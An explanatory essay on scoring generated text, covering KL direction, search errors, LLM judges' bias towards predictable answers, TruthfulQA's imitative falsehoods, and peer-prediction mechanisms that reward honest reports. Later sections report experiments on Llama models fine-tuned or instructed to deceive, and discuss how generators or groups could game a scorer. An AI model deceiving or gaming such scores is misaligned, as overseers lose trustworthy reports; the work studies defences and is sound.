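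Huszár (2015) argued in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that the second direction is closer to what people want from generated text. He assumed that people who judge a model by its samples dislike samples that surprise them. If they also have an accurate sense of what natural text is like, their average surprise is −Σ π(x) log P(x). A generator could minimise this by always producing the most likely text, so he added the entropy term, which gives KL(π to P).

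The direction of the KL divergence matters when a model is too simple to match the truth. Suppose answers to some question come in two distinct styles, and the model can represent only one style or a blurred mixture of both. Minimising KL(P to π) favours the mixture, because the penalty for giving almost no probability to something people write is enormous. The model then produces many texts between the two styles that nobody would write. Minimising KL(π to P) favours picking one style, because the penalty falls on anything the model writes that people wouldn't. Huszár used this difference to explain why models trained in the usual way sometimes produced implausible text.

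Huszár acknowledged that his preferred objective is difficult to use in practice. Developers have samples from P but not its probabilities, so they can't compute log P(x) for a new text. Own-probability scores replace P with a language model q, so the generator inherits q's errors. Huszár instead proposed a family of divergences that lie between the two directions of KL divergence. Developers can approximate these by training a second model to tell real samples from generated ones, though he noted that it was unclear how to do this for discrete data such as text.

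He also examined scheduled sampling, a 2015 training method meant to help models recover from their own mistakes. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the real tokens before it. In scheduled sampling, the developer replaces some of those earlier tokens with ones the model has generated, increasingly many as training goes on, but still trains the model to predict the real next token.

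Replacing real words with the model's own during training changes the optimum. Suppose the only real texts are "heavy rain" and "bright sun", each with probability 0.5. If the real text is "bright sun" and the model's own first word is "heavy", training rewards the model for predicting "sun" after "heavy". When the model's words replace all the real first words, the first word carries no information about the second, so the best prediction after either first word is "rain" or "sun" with probability 0.5 each. The optimal model therefore gives "heavy sun" a probability of 0.25, although it never occurs in real text. Huszár proved this for any two-token text and showed that partial replacement leads to an optimum between the true distribution and the one in which the two words are independent.

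Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár speculated that the developers had stopped training before the model got near the wrong optimum. If so, an improper score may give good results only while optimisation is weak.

### What the most probable texts look like

Even under the true distribution, the most probable text can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence has a probability of less than one in 10²², and almost every sequence that occurs has around 60 heads. The same is true of text, because a writer makes many choices and rarely makes the most likely one every time.

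For years, weak search hid this problem in machine translation. Translation systems usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search for the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

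They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8 per cent of them, the model's most probable translation was empty. The BLEU score was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and its translations were usable only because of these errors. With a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 per cent of the sentences.

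A model can rank an empty translation above a good one. If each token of a good twenty-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. A model that gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 therefore ranks the empty one higher. The model is partly at fault, because a good human translator would never produce an empty translation. But even a perfect model would give each good translation a small probability, because there are so many of them.

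A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length of the text. Stahlberg and Byrne could complete this slower search for 48 per cent of sentences. On those sentences, dividing by length raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, while ordinary beam search without it scored 37.0. They concluded that dividing by length corrects the length of the translations but does not fix the underlying fault in the model.

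In open-ended writing, the most probable texts tend to be repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web pages in several ways, and compared the results with human text. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means more probable text. The last column below converts perplexity back into an average log-probability.

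| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a repetition loop | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | -0.39 |
| Always taking the likeliest next token | 1.50 | 73.66% | -0.41 |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | -2.52 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% | -3.12 |

An own-probability score would rank both kinds of repetitive text far above human writing. Loops reinforce themselves because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it has already occurred. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that larger models would not remove the difference, since people avoid stating the obvious and so choose less predictable, more informative words. They argued that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, not the lowest possible.

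GPT-2 and the translation models of 2019 are far weaker than current systems, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how often a newer model would give the highest score to an empty or repetitive text. But the argument from the weighted average does not depend on the model's quality. The highest-scoring text may be more sensible under a better scorer, but the generator will still do best by producing it every time.

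### Judges that prefer predictable text

Many developers now use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, instead of computing log-probabilities. This would avoid the problem if the judgment didn't depend on the probability the model assigns to each answer, but there is evidence that it often does.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of experts. The summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower average perplexity than those the experts gave top marks. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings when the source document had high perplexity, even though the predictability of the source is not a quality of the summary. The experts' ratings showed no such correlation.

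Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, connected this to LLM judges' preference for their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they had preferred the other model's. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they studied the cause in open models. Most of these favoured low-perplexity answers, generally more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not they had written the answers themselves. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges may favour their own answers because those answers are predictable to them.

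More recent experiments support part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, including Llama and Qwen. No judge saw its own text, but each saw answers from another model in its family. Judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than other judges supported those same answers. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

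The average log-probability per token was -0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and -1.38 for the others, so a typical token in the family's answers was about twice as probable. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. They describe this as an association because they did not vary the probability of the answers while keeping everything else the same.

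Other results suggest that probability is only one of several causes:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all in the most predictable quarter for a given judge. Self-preference remained, clearly on a coding test (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) and barely on a health test (1.03).
- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, of about -0.3 to -0.4, between a judge's preferences and the difference in log-perplexity. A judge choosing between an English and a Chinese answer leaned towards English even when that difference was held constant.
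- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the stylistic traces that identify a model. A judge's own choices should still have been the most familiar to it, but self-preference was no longer significant after controls for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judge.

Quality is hard to control for. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better, and subtracts an independent gold-standard rating to correct for this. The size of the perplexity effect is therefore uncertain and probably varies with the judge and the task. But a generator trained to maximize a judge's score has some incentive to write text to which that judge assigns high probability, even if nobody intended to reward that.

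### Why a perfect model of human writing rewards misconceptions

Even if a scorer's probabilities exactly match how often people write each text, it will score a common error, such as the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, above the truth if people write the error more often. The entropy correction doesn't fix this, because the best-scoring generator is then one that matches the scorer's probabilities. If 60 per cent of the texts about breaking a mirror predict seven years of bad luck, that generator will repeat the superstition 60 per cent of the time.

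Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely under the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same kind. When asked about the mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described, truthfully but unhelpfully, what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

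In one version of the test, Lin and colleagues used an own-probability score directly. They computed the probability that a model gave to each of several true and false answers, and took the share that went to the true ones. No model did significantly better than chance, and larger models again did worse. This would be expected if larger models better predicted what people write, including misconceptions. But Lin and colleagues had selected more than half of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so some of the errors may have had other causes, such as unusual wording.

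The trend with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, found that the most capable models now often had the highest scores. Scores also seemed to rise with size among base models, which have learned only to predict text. At the same level of general ability, though, base models scored substantially lower than models trained further for conversation, which suggests that the further training makes models more truthful.

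Larger base models may be better at inferring from the context what kind of writer would be answering. A scorer gives more probability to medical facts when the context suggests a medical textbook than when it suggests a chat between strangers. An evaluator can use this by describing a reliable source in the context c, but the score then depends on what such sources usually write, and even reliable sources make mistakes.

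The benchmark itself also had problems. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on the new version, although it gave them fewer answers to compare, and the creators concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much.

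The new version has a similar weakness. According to *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), a classifier that uses six surface features, such as length and hedging, picks the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time without seeing the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. Removing the pairs whose style most revealed the true answer left 476 of 790 and brought the classifier close to chance, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. This is a reason to check that true and false answers are written in the same style before using log-probabilities to choose between them.

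### Detecting text that does not read well

An own-probability score is still useful for finding badly written text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, text sampled from the model's full distribution was often incoherent, and its perplexity was nearly twice that of human writing. Garbled word order, missing words and sudden changes of subject make the next token harder to predict, which lowers the text's log-probability. The score works best when the candidates have the same meaning and about the same length, because differences in probability then come mostly from the wording.

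The evaluator should use a text's probability to flag suspicious texts, but should not reward a text for being more probable. She can measure the range of log-probabilities per token for good human texts of the same type and inspect any text that falls outside it. She needs a limit at both ends, since a text far below the range may be garbled and one far above it may repeat itself over and over. Some of the texts she flags will be good, because an unusual name or a surprising discovery also lowers a text's probability.

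## Scoring a text by how well it predicts a reference

A reference-prediction score is log q(y given x and c). The generator's text x influences the forecast q, but the generator does not write the reference y. The context c stays fixed, so the formulas omit it again. To see what this score rewards at its best, suppose the scorer is perfect, meaning that q(y given x) is the true probability of each reference y when an honest generator reports x.

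### Why honesty is optimal

Suppose the generator has some information x, such as a judgement of a paper it has read, and can report either x or something else, x′. The scorer's forecast assumes that the report is honest, so reporting x′ produces the forecast P(y given x′). The reference still follows P(y given x), because the report does not affect it. The generator's expected score is therefore

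Σ P(y given x) log P(y given x′) = −H(y given x) − KL(P given x to P given x′)

Here H(y given x) is the entropy of the reference for someone who knows x. The generator's report affects only the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero for an honest report, so no other report can score higher than an honest one.

This is the same calculation as for the rain forecaster, except that the generator never states a probability. It writes down the information it has, and the scorer uses that text to assign a probability to the reference. If some of that information is wrong, the text can still score well when the reference contains the same mistake.

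Honesty is strictly better than every alternative if different information always leads to different predictions of the reference. Economists call this condition stochastic relevance. When it fails, some lies score as well as the truth. For example, if a typo on page nine has no bearing on what the other reviewer will write, inventing one doesn't lower a reviewer's score. For the same reason, two paraphrases that carry the same information get the same score, whereas an own-probability score is higher for the more predictable wording.

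*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that do economic theory, includes a case where the condition fails completely. One of its three methods was meant to reward graders for honest grades through peer prediction, but the quantity used to score each grader was independent of what that grader had observed. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme, since such a score cannot reward honesty.

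### A two-signal example

Two reviewers visit the same restaurant, and each receives a private signal, either good or bad. If her peer is honest, the peer will say "good" with probability 0.6 when a reviewer's own signal is good and 0.3 when it is bad. Her expected scores are then as follows.

| Her signal | Chance her peer says "good" | Expected score if she reports "good" | Expected score if she reports "bad" |
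|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | -0.673 | -0.865 |
| Bad | 0.3 | -0.795 | -0.611 |

When the signal is "good", an honest report has an expected score of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = -0.673. Reporting "bad" instead makes the scorer forecast "good" with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected score to 0.6 log 0.3 + 0.4 log 0.7 = -0.865. The difference, 0.192, is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

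Honesty scores better only on average. When she has a good signal, her peer still says "bad" 40 per cent of the time, and she then scores -0.916 for honesty when lying would have scored -0.357. A reviewer who judges the system by a few scores could easily conclude that lying scores better.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed this method for product ratings, academic reviews and other judgements that nobody can verify. A central body collects the ratings and pairs each rater with another. It uses the first rater's rating to calculate the probability of each rating the second might give, and pays the first according to a strictly proper scoring rule. They proved that if the other raters are honest, the first rater's only best response is to be honest too.

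Paying raters for agreeing would be simpler, but it can reward lying. In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are good and half are bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience lowers her opinion of the product, but still thinks the next buyer has a 0.54 probability of a good experience. If the central body paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would report a good experience.

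By the paper's figures, a rater who had a bad experience expects a log score of -0.69 if she reports it and -0.75 if she hides it. A favourable report would raise the forecast probability that the other rating is favourable to 0.71, which she knows is too high. Because the score rewards an accurate forecast of the other rating, a rater in the minority has no reason to change her report to match the majority.

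To make these forecasts, the central body must know the prior, which is how common each type of product is and how often each type produces each rating. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating it from past ratings. This is feasible for one-to-five-star ratings, but almost every written review is unique, so the central body couldn't learn how one review predicts another by counting past reviews.

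Their mechanism can also fail if a rater has relevant information that she can't report on the form. They describe an economist on a grant panel who has her own opinion of a proposal and some idea of what computer scientists will think of it. If she can report only her own opinion, she may distort it to bring the forecast closer to what she expects the next reviewer to say. They recommend asking for the extra information separately. A written review can include it, which is one advantage of text over ratings.

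### Replacing the prior with a language model

Lu and colleagues used a language model to supply the missing prior. Their generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) scores a review x as log q(y given x), where y is the peer's review. Words such as "training" become more probable in y if x mentions a new learning algorithm, and a complaint about a proof becomes more probable if x identifies a gap in that proof.

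They wanted to reward hard work as well as honesty, so they compared three levels of effort. A hard-working reviewer learns x. A lazy one learns only part of it, x_low, such as what a paper's introduction reveals. One who does no work learns nothing. If the peer works hard and reports honestly, the best expected score for each reviewer under a perfect scorer is as follows.

| Effort | Highest possible expected score | Minimum loss compared with high effort |
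|---|---|---|
| High | −H(y given x) | 0 |
| Low | −H(y given x_low) | I(x; y given x_low) |
| None | −H(y) | I(x; y) |

The mutual information I(x; y) equals H(y) − H(y given x) and measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about y, on average. I(x; y given x_low) is the further reduction from x for someone who already knows x_low. An inaccurate scorer shrinks these guaranteed losses and can even make a lie score better than the truth.

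The payment per unit of score must be large enough to cover the cost of effort. Lu and colleagues set it by dividing the extra cost of high effort by the mutual information it adds, first compared with low effort and then with no effort, and using the larger result.

Weakly related reviews require large payments. In the restaurant example, if both reviewers form their judgements in the same way, the given probabilities imply that three in seven visits produce a good signal, and the mutual information is only 0.045. If a visit costs a reviewer $5 of effort and she could submit a blank review instead, each unit of score has to be worth at least $110. An honest reviewer with a bad signal then receives $93 more if her peer says "bad" than if he says "good", so her payment depends mostly on luck.

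GPPM also rewards the lazy reviewer, because even x_low helps to predict y. The variant with a synopsis θ, GSPPM, therefore uses log q(y given x and θ). Mutual information splits into two parts:

I(x; y) = I(x_low; y) + I(x; y given x_low)

If the synopsis contains everything the lazy reviewer knows and nothing else about x, GSPPM removes the first part of the reward and keeps the second. Lazy reviewers then earn no more than those who do nothing, while the difference in reward between hard-working and lazy reviewers stays the same.

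### Calculating the probability of a review

Lu and colleagues' main implementation, which they call Token, uses Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contains the first review and states that the model is the second reviewer. The score is the log-probability the model assigns to the peer's actual review.

When the original reviews are scored this way, much of the score depends on similarities that shouldn't count. Most reviewers begin by summarising the paper, so one summary helps to predict another, and a shared writing style helps too. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each conference review before scoring, and used GPT-3.5 for restaurant reviews. They told GPT-4 to leave out the paper's topic, methods and findings. The rewritten conference review is a list of short statements, each beginning with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer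 criticizes".

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a second implementation, Judgment. It splits the peer's review into separate judgements, and GPT-4 rates how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each one, from -3 to 3. Each point represents roughly a doubling or halving of the judgement's probability. The score is the sum of the ratings.

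The Judgment score is not proper, even with perfect ratings, because it counts only the judgements that the peer made. Suppose the peer will criticise the experiments with probability 0.6. The full log score for a forecast p has expected value 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. Without the second term, it is highest at p = 1. A candidate could therefore raise its score by making every possible judgement seem more likely. Lu and colleagues present the method as a heuristic for models whose probabilities are hidden, and they leave out the second term because they had no list of all the judgements a reviewer might make.

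### Tests on conference and restaurant reviews

Lu and colleagues tested these scores on two collections of reviews. The first had 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when reviewers rarely used language models. The second had 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They drew two reviews of the same item, scored the first against the second, made the first worse, and scored it again. They did this 500 times for ICLR and 1,000 times for Yelp.

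The table gives the average fall in the GPPM score. The Token and Judgment columns use different units.

| Change to the first review | ICLR, Token | ICLR, Judgment | Yelp, Token | Yelp, Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a review of another item | 20.78 | 4.52 | 5.01 | 1.06 |
| Delete every other sentence | 5.12 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Delete every other judgement | 8.86 | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

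All the drops were statistically significant except the 0.15 for deleted sentences on Yelp. The older mechanism, which uses only numerical ratings, also penalised reviews of the wrong item, but much less reliably. The written reviews evidently contained a lot of shared information that the ratings did not.

The Yelp results are weaker, and deleting half of a restaurant review often raised its score. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because restaurant reviews are shorter and more varied, which makes them harder for the model to predict. A small average penalty is enough to satisfy the theory, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a single review is good.

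They then replaced human ICLR reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote when given the paper. A positive number in the next table means the human reviews scored higher on average.

| Scoring method (Token) | Human minus GPT-3.5 | Human minus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM, rewritten reviews | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| GSPPM, rewritten reviews | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| GPPM, original reviews | 8.1 | -0.5 |
| GSPPM, original reviews | 13.8 | 12.9 |

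With rewritten reviews, both mechanisms ranked human reviews first, GPT-4 second and GPT-3.5 third. Without rewriting, GPPM did not distinguish human reviews from GPT-4's, presumably because GPT-4 wrote convincing summaries of the papers. Adding the abstract restored the difference, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then scored about equally badly. Lu and colleagues suspect this was because the two models write in a similar style.

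The differences between individual reviews were noisy. For GPT-4 and rewritten reviews, the average difference under GPPM was 2.9, with a standard deviation of 20.5. The differences were roughly normal, so a human review would beat GPT-4's in about 56 per cent of comparisons under GPPM and about 64 per cent under GSPPM. To be 95 per cent confident that the human average would be higher, an evaluator would need about 135 comparisons with GPPM but only about 20 with GSPPM.

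The experiment also assumes that the human reviews were the best, which was plausible given the models of 2023. But the references were also written by humans, so the human reviews may score higher partly because they resemble other human reviews. Rewriting should reduce this effect but may not remove it. None of the reviewers was trying to raise this score, and Lu and colleagues say they did not study more sophisticated manipulation.

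### Subtracting what the scorer could already predict

The raw score log q(y given x) depends heavily on the reference. Suppose one peer writes a 20-token review and another writes a 200-token review. Before seeing any candidate, the scorer gives each review's tokens an average log-probability of -2, so the starting scores are -40 and -400. If one candidate raises the first score to -34 and another raises the second to -390, the first candidate has a far higher raw score, although the second improved the forecast more.

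Subtracting the baseline log q(y) solves this problem:

log q(y given x) − log q(y) = log [q(y given x) / q(y)]

The two candidates now score 6 and 10. Each score is a difference called pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the candidate made the reference more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if the probability didn't change. If the scorer also reads a context, the context belongs in both terms, so that the candidate gets no credit for repeating it.

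Subtracting log q(y) does not change the incentive to be honest, because the generator cannot influence that term. In the restaurant example, a reviewer with a good signal still loses 0.192 on average by lying. This argument assumes that the baseline does not depend on the candidate and that the generator cannot choose the item. If reviewers can choose which restaurant to review, the raw score rewards picking places with short, predictable reviews, whereas the score with the baseline subtracted rewards picking places where they can add more information.

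For honest reports and a perfect scorer, the average of the difference is

H(y) − H(y given x) = I(x; y)

When the restaurant reviewer gets a good signal, she scores 0.336 if her peer says "good" and -0.357 if he says "bad", or 0.059 on average. When she gets a bad signal, she averages 0.035. Weighting these two averages by how often each signal occurs gives the mutual information of 0.045 again.

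### Why processing a candidate cannot raise its average score

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, built a general theory on this connection. They propose paying each person the mutual information between her report and a peer's. Many lies are a form of data processing, in which a person transforms what she knows before reporting it. Processing can destroy information about the peer's report but cannot create it.

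This is the data-processing inequality, and its proof is short. Let z be any text that someone produces from x without further information about y. There are two ways to split the information that x and z together contain about y:

I(x; y) + I(z; y given x) = I(z; y) + I(x; y given z)

Anyone who knows x learns nothing more about y from z, so the second term on the left is zero. Therefore I(z; y) = I(x; y) − I(x; y given z). The last term is never negative, so z cannot contain more information about y than x does.

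If the restaurant reviewer randomly reports the opposite of her signal one time in five, the mutual information falls from 0.045 to 0.016. Padding, translating or rearranging a review cannot raise the mutual information. Reading the paper again could, because that brings in new information. Looking at the peer's review could also raise it, so evaluators must keep the reference hidden from the generator.

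The inequality also applies to Lu and colleagues' rewriting step, which deliberately discards information. Replacing an ICLR review with a review of a different paper lowered the score by 55.4 on average when the original reviews were used, and by 20.8 after rewriting. The original reviews predicted each other better, but partly because of shared summaries and style. Mutual information includes everything two texts have in common, so the designer has to remove whatever she does not want to reward.

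### When the reference's author is also paid

The proof that honesty is optimal treats the reference as fixed. This is reasonable if the reference is a known answer, or a translation by someone whose pay does not depend on the score. But in peer prediction, each person's report is also someone else's reference, so the best report depends on what the others do.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But it is not always the best strategy if others lie. Suppose the restaurant reviewer has a bad signal but knows that her peer says "good" about every restaurant. She scores log 0.3 = -1.204 if she is honest and log 0.6 = -0.511 if she says "good". If both reviewers always say "good", neither can gain by changing her report, so this is an equilibrium too.

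With two possible signals, each reviewer has four simple strategies: tell the truth, always say "good", always say "bad", or always say the opposite of her signal. In this example, each is an equilibrium if both reviewers adopt it. The next table gives each reviewer's average score. The last column shows the score after the evaluator has refitted the scorer so that its probabilities match the reports reviewers actually send.

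| What both reviewers do | Log score | Minus the baseline, original scorer | Minus the baseline, refitted scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | -0.637 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Always say "good" | -0.511 | 0.336 | 0 |
| Always say "bad" | -0.357 | 0.203 | 0 |
| Say the opposite | -0.660 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

With the original scorer, both uninformative strategies score higher than honesty, whether or not the evaluator subtracts the baseline. The original scorer treats each "good" as evidence about the restaurant, so it rewards agreement even between reviewers whose reports no longer depend on the restaurant. Subtracting the baseline leaves each reviewer's own incentives unchanged, but a group can still gain by lying together.

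In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) found that the honest equilibrium in peer prediction typically does not have the highest expected payment. For two possible signals, they showed how to choose the scoring rule and modify the mechanism so that the honest equilibrium does. They did not extend the method to larger sets of signals or to free text.

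Refitting the scorer removes the reward for uninformative reports. If everyone says "good", the refitted scorer predicts "good" before reading any candidate, so nobody is rewarded. But saying the opposite now earns exactly the same score as honesty, because swapping the two words preserves all the information. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no mechanism without access to the prior can reward honesty strictly more than such relabelling.

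A language model with fixed probabilities has a kind of prior, because it has learned what "good" means from ordinary writing. This prior can help separate honesty from relabelling, although in the table it favours honesty only before the baseline is subtracted. The designer therefore faces a trade-off between a fixed scorer, which may over-reward people who all say the same thing, and one that keeps learning from the reports, which may drift from the words' original meanings.

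Kong and Schoenebeck obtain a much stronger result if everyone answers many similar questions. The evaluator can then estimate the mutual information from the reports themselves, and honesty maximizes a person's expected payment whatever the others do. Guarantees are harder to get with only one question. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which uninformative equilibria still exist but pay everyone zero, which is less than the honest equilibrium pays. The paper identifies only one earlier single-question mechanism with this guarantee.

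It is unclear how often people settle on the dishonest equilibria. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which people reported their signals truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites another study in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem, and simulations of agents that learn from their payments, in which honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. The simulation result matters for language models because training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns more reward.

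Evaluators can make coordination harder by choosing each person's peer at random after all the reports are in and having an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns, as Miller and colleagues suggest. Where the truth is available, evaluators can also check a random fraction of reports against it, which gives people a reason to do the work regardless of what their peers report.

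## Choosing a reference so that the score rewards truth

A reference-prediction score rewards a generator for helping the scorer predict the reference. If the reference repeats a mistake, the generator gets the highest score by helping the scorer predict that mistake. A designer who wants true answers therefore has to consider where the reference comes from. The reference can be another person's or model's answer, a set of labels that a model produces for itself, an expert's text, or an event that happens after the generator has written its text.

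### When agreement is evidence of truth

Peer answers are good references if the only thing that links them to the candidate is the truth. Statisticians call this conditional independence: for someone who already knows the truth, seeing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. If T is the truth, everything that the candidate x reveals about the peer's answer y then goes through T, and the data-processing inequality gives

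I(x; y) ≤ I(x; T)

With a perfect scorer and the baseline subtracted, a generator can therefore earn no more on average than its answer reveals about the truth.

Two language models trained on the same web pages are unlikely to meet this condition, because they can pick up the same mistakes. Suppose each question asks whether a claim is true, and half of the claims are. The training data is right on 80 per cent of the questions and contains a common mistake on the rest. The peer is also right on 80 per cent of the questions, and its errors may be either unrelated to those in the training data or identical to them. The next table shows the candidate's average score minus the baseline, using a scorer whose probabilities match the models' actual answers.

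| Candidate | Accuracy | Peer with unrelated errors | Peer that repeats the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Repeats the training data | 80% | 0.066 | 0.693 |

When the candidate's errors are unrelated to the peer's, a more accurate candidate scores higher. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of questions, while a candidate that is always right agrees with the same peer on 80 per cent. But if the peer repeats the training data, a candidate that does the same always agrees with it and scores log 2 = 0.693, the maximum on such questions. A candidate that is always right scores less than a third of that because it disagrees with the peer on every common mistake, so training on this score would teach a generator to stop correcting those mistakes.

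A written answer can mention both the mistake and the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. In the example, a candidate that writes "most people believe this, but it is false" also earns 0.693, because the scorer can predict the peer's answer from it. However, deleting "but it is false" would not lower the score, because the common mistake alone is enough for that prediction.

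Adding more peers doesn't help if they all learned from the same data. It is more useful to add peers whose mistakes have different causes, such as a person who has taken a measurement or a model that has looked up a source the others lack. A designer can check a pair of peers on questions with known answers by counting how often both are wrong in the same way. In the example, this happens on 4 per cent of questions if the errors are unrelated and on 20 per cent if they are shared.

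### Using peer answers against a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could make a model truthful again after training it to deceive. They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. Four copies of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question in free text.

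The scorer, SmolLM-135M, has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models it scored. For each forecast, its context included three earlier questions with both models' answers, so that it could pick up how the two models' answers were related. It then computed the probability of the second model's answer to the new question, with and without the first model's answer in the context.

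Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which gave about 120,000 pairs, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the other. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also tried building the pairs from the ratings of a judge, a model that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny scorer restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with seven billion parameters.

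This is an impressive result for such a small scorer, but the conditions were favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, and all four were copies of one model, so the honest answers probably had similar reasoning and mistakes. The training restored accuracy the model had before the deceptive fine-tuning. When Qiu and colleagues applied it to ordinary models, it seemed to change them little. The experiment therefore supports peer prediction as a defence against a deceptive minority, but gives little reason to expect it to correct mistakes that all participants share.

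They also used the scores to compare models without training them. Answers from Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters tended to score higher the larger the model. Average scores by subject correlated with accuracy at 0.50 overall, but the correlation varied a great deal:

| Subject area | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
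| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | -0.56 |

In mathematics, there can be many different wrong answers to a question, while correct answers agree, so agreement is good evidence of truth. In general knowledge, models may agree most on a popular error. This would explain the pattern, though Qiu and colleagues did not test it. They found a similar divide in how well the scores exposed deception, and suggest that participants' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects.

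### Why a weaker scorer can resist deception better

Qiu and colleagues' most surprising finding was that peer prediction scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the models being evaluated, called participants, became larger relative to the scorer. They gave honest instructions to some copies of a model and deceptive instructions to others, then measured how well the scores predicted which were honest. The participants had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction still did well when the participants were more than 100 times the scorer's size, whereas judges did worse than guessing when they evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

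Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror who hears an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the testimony changes their forecast little. A juror who can't solve the problem has to rely on the testimony, so their forecast gets much better with an honest informant and much worse with a deceptive one, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores.

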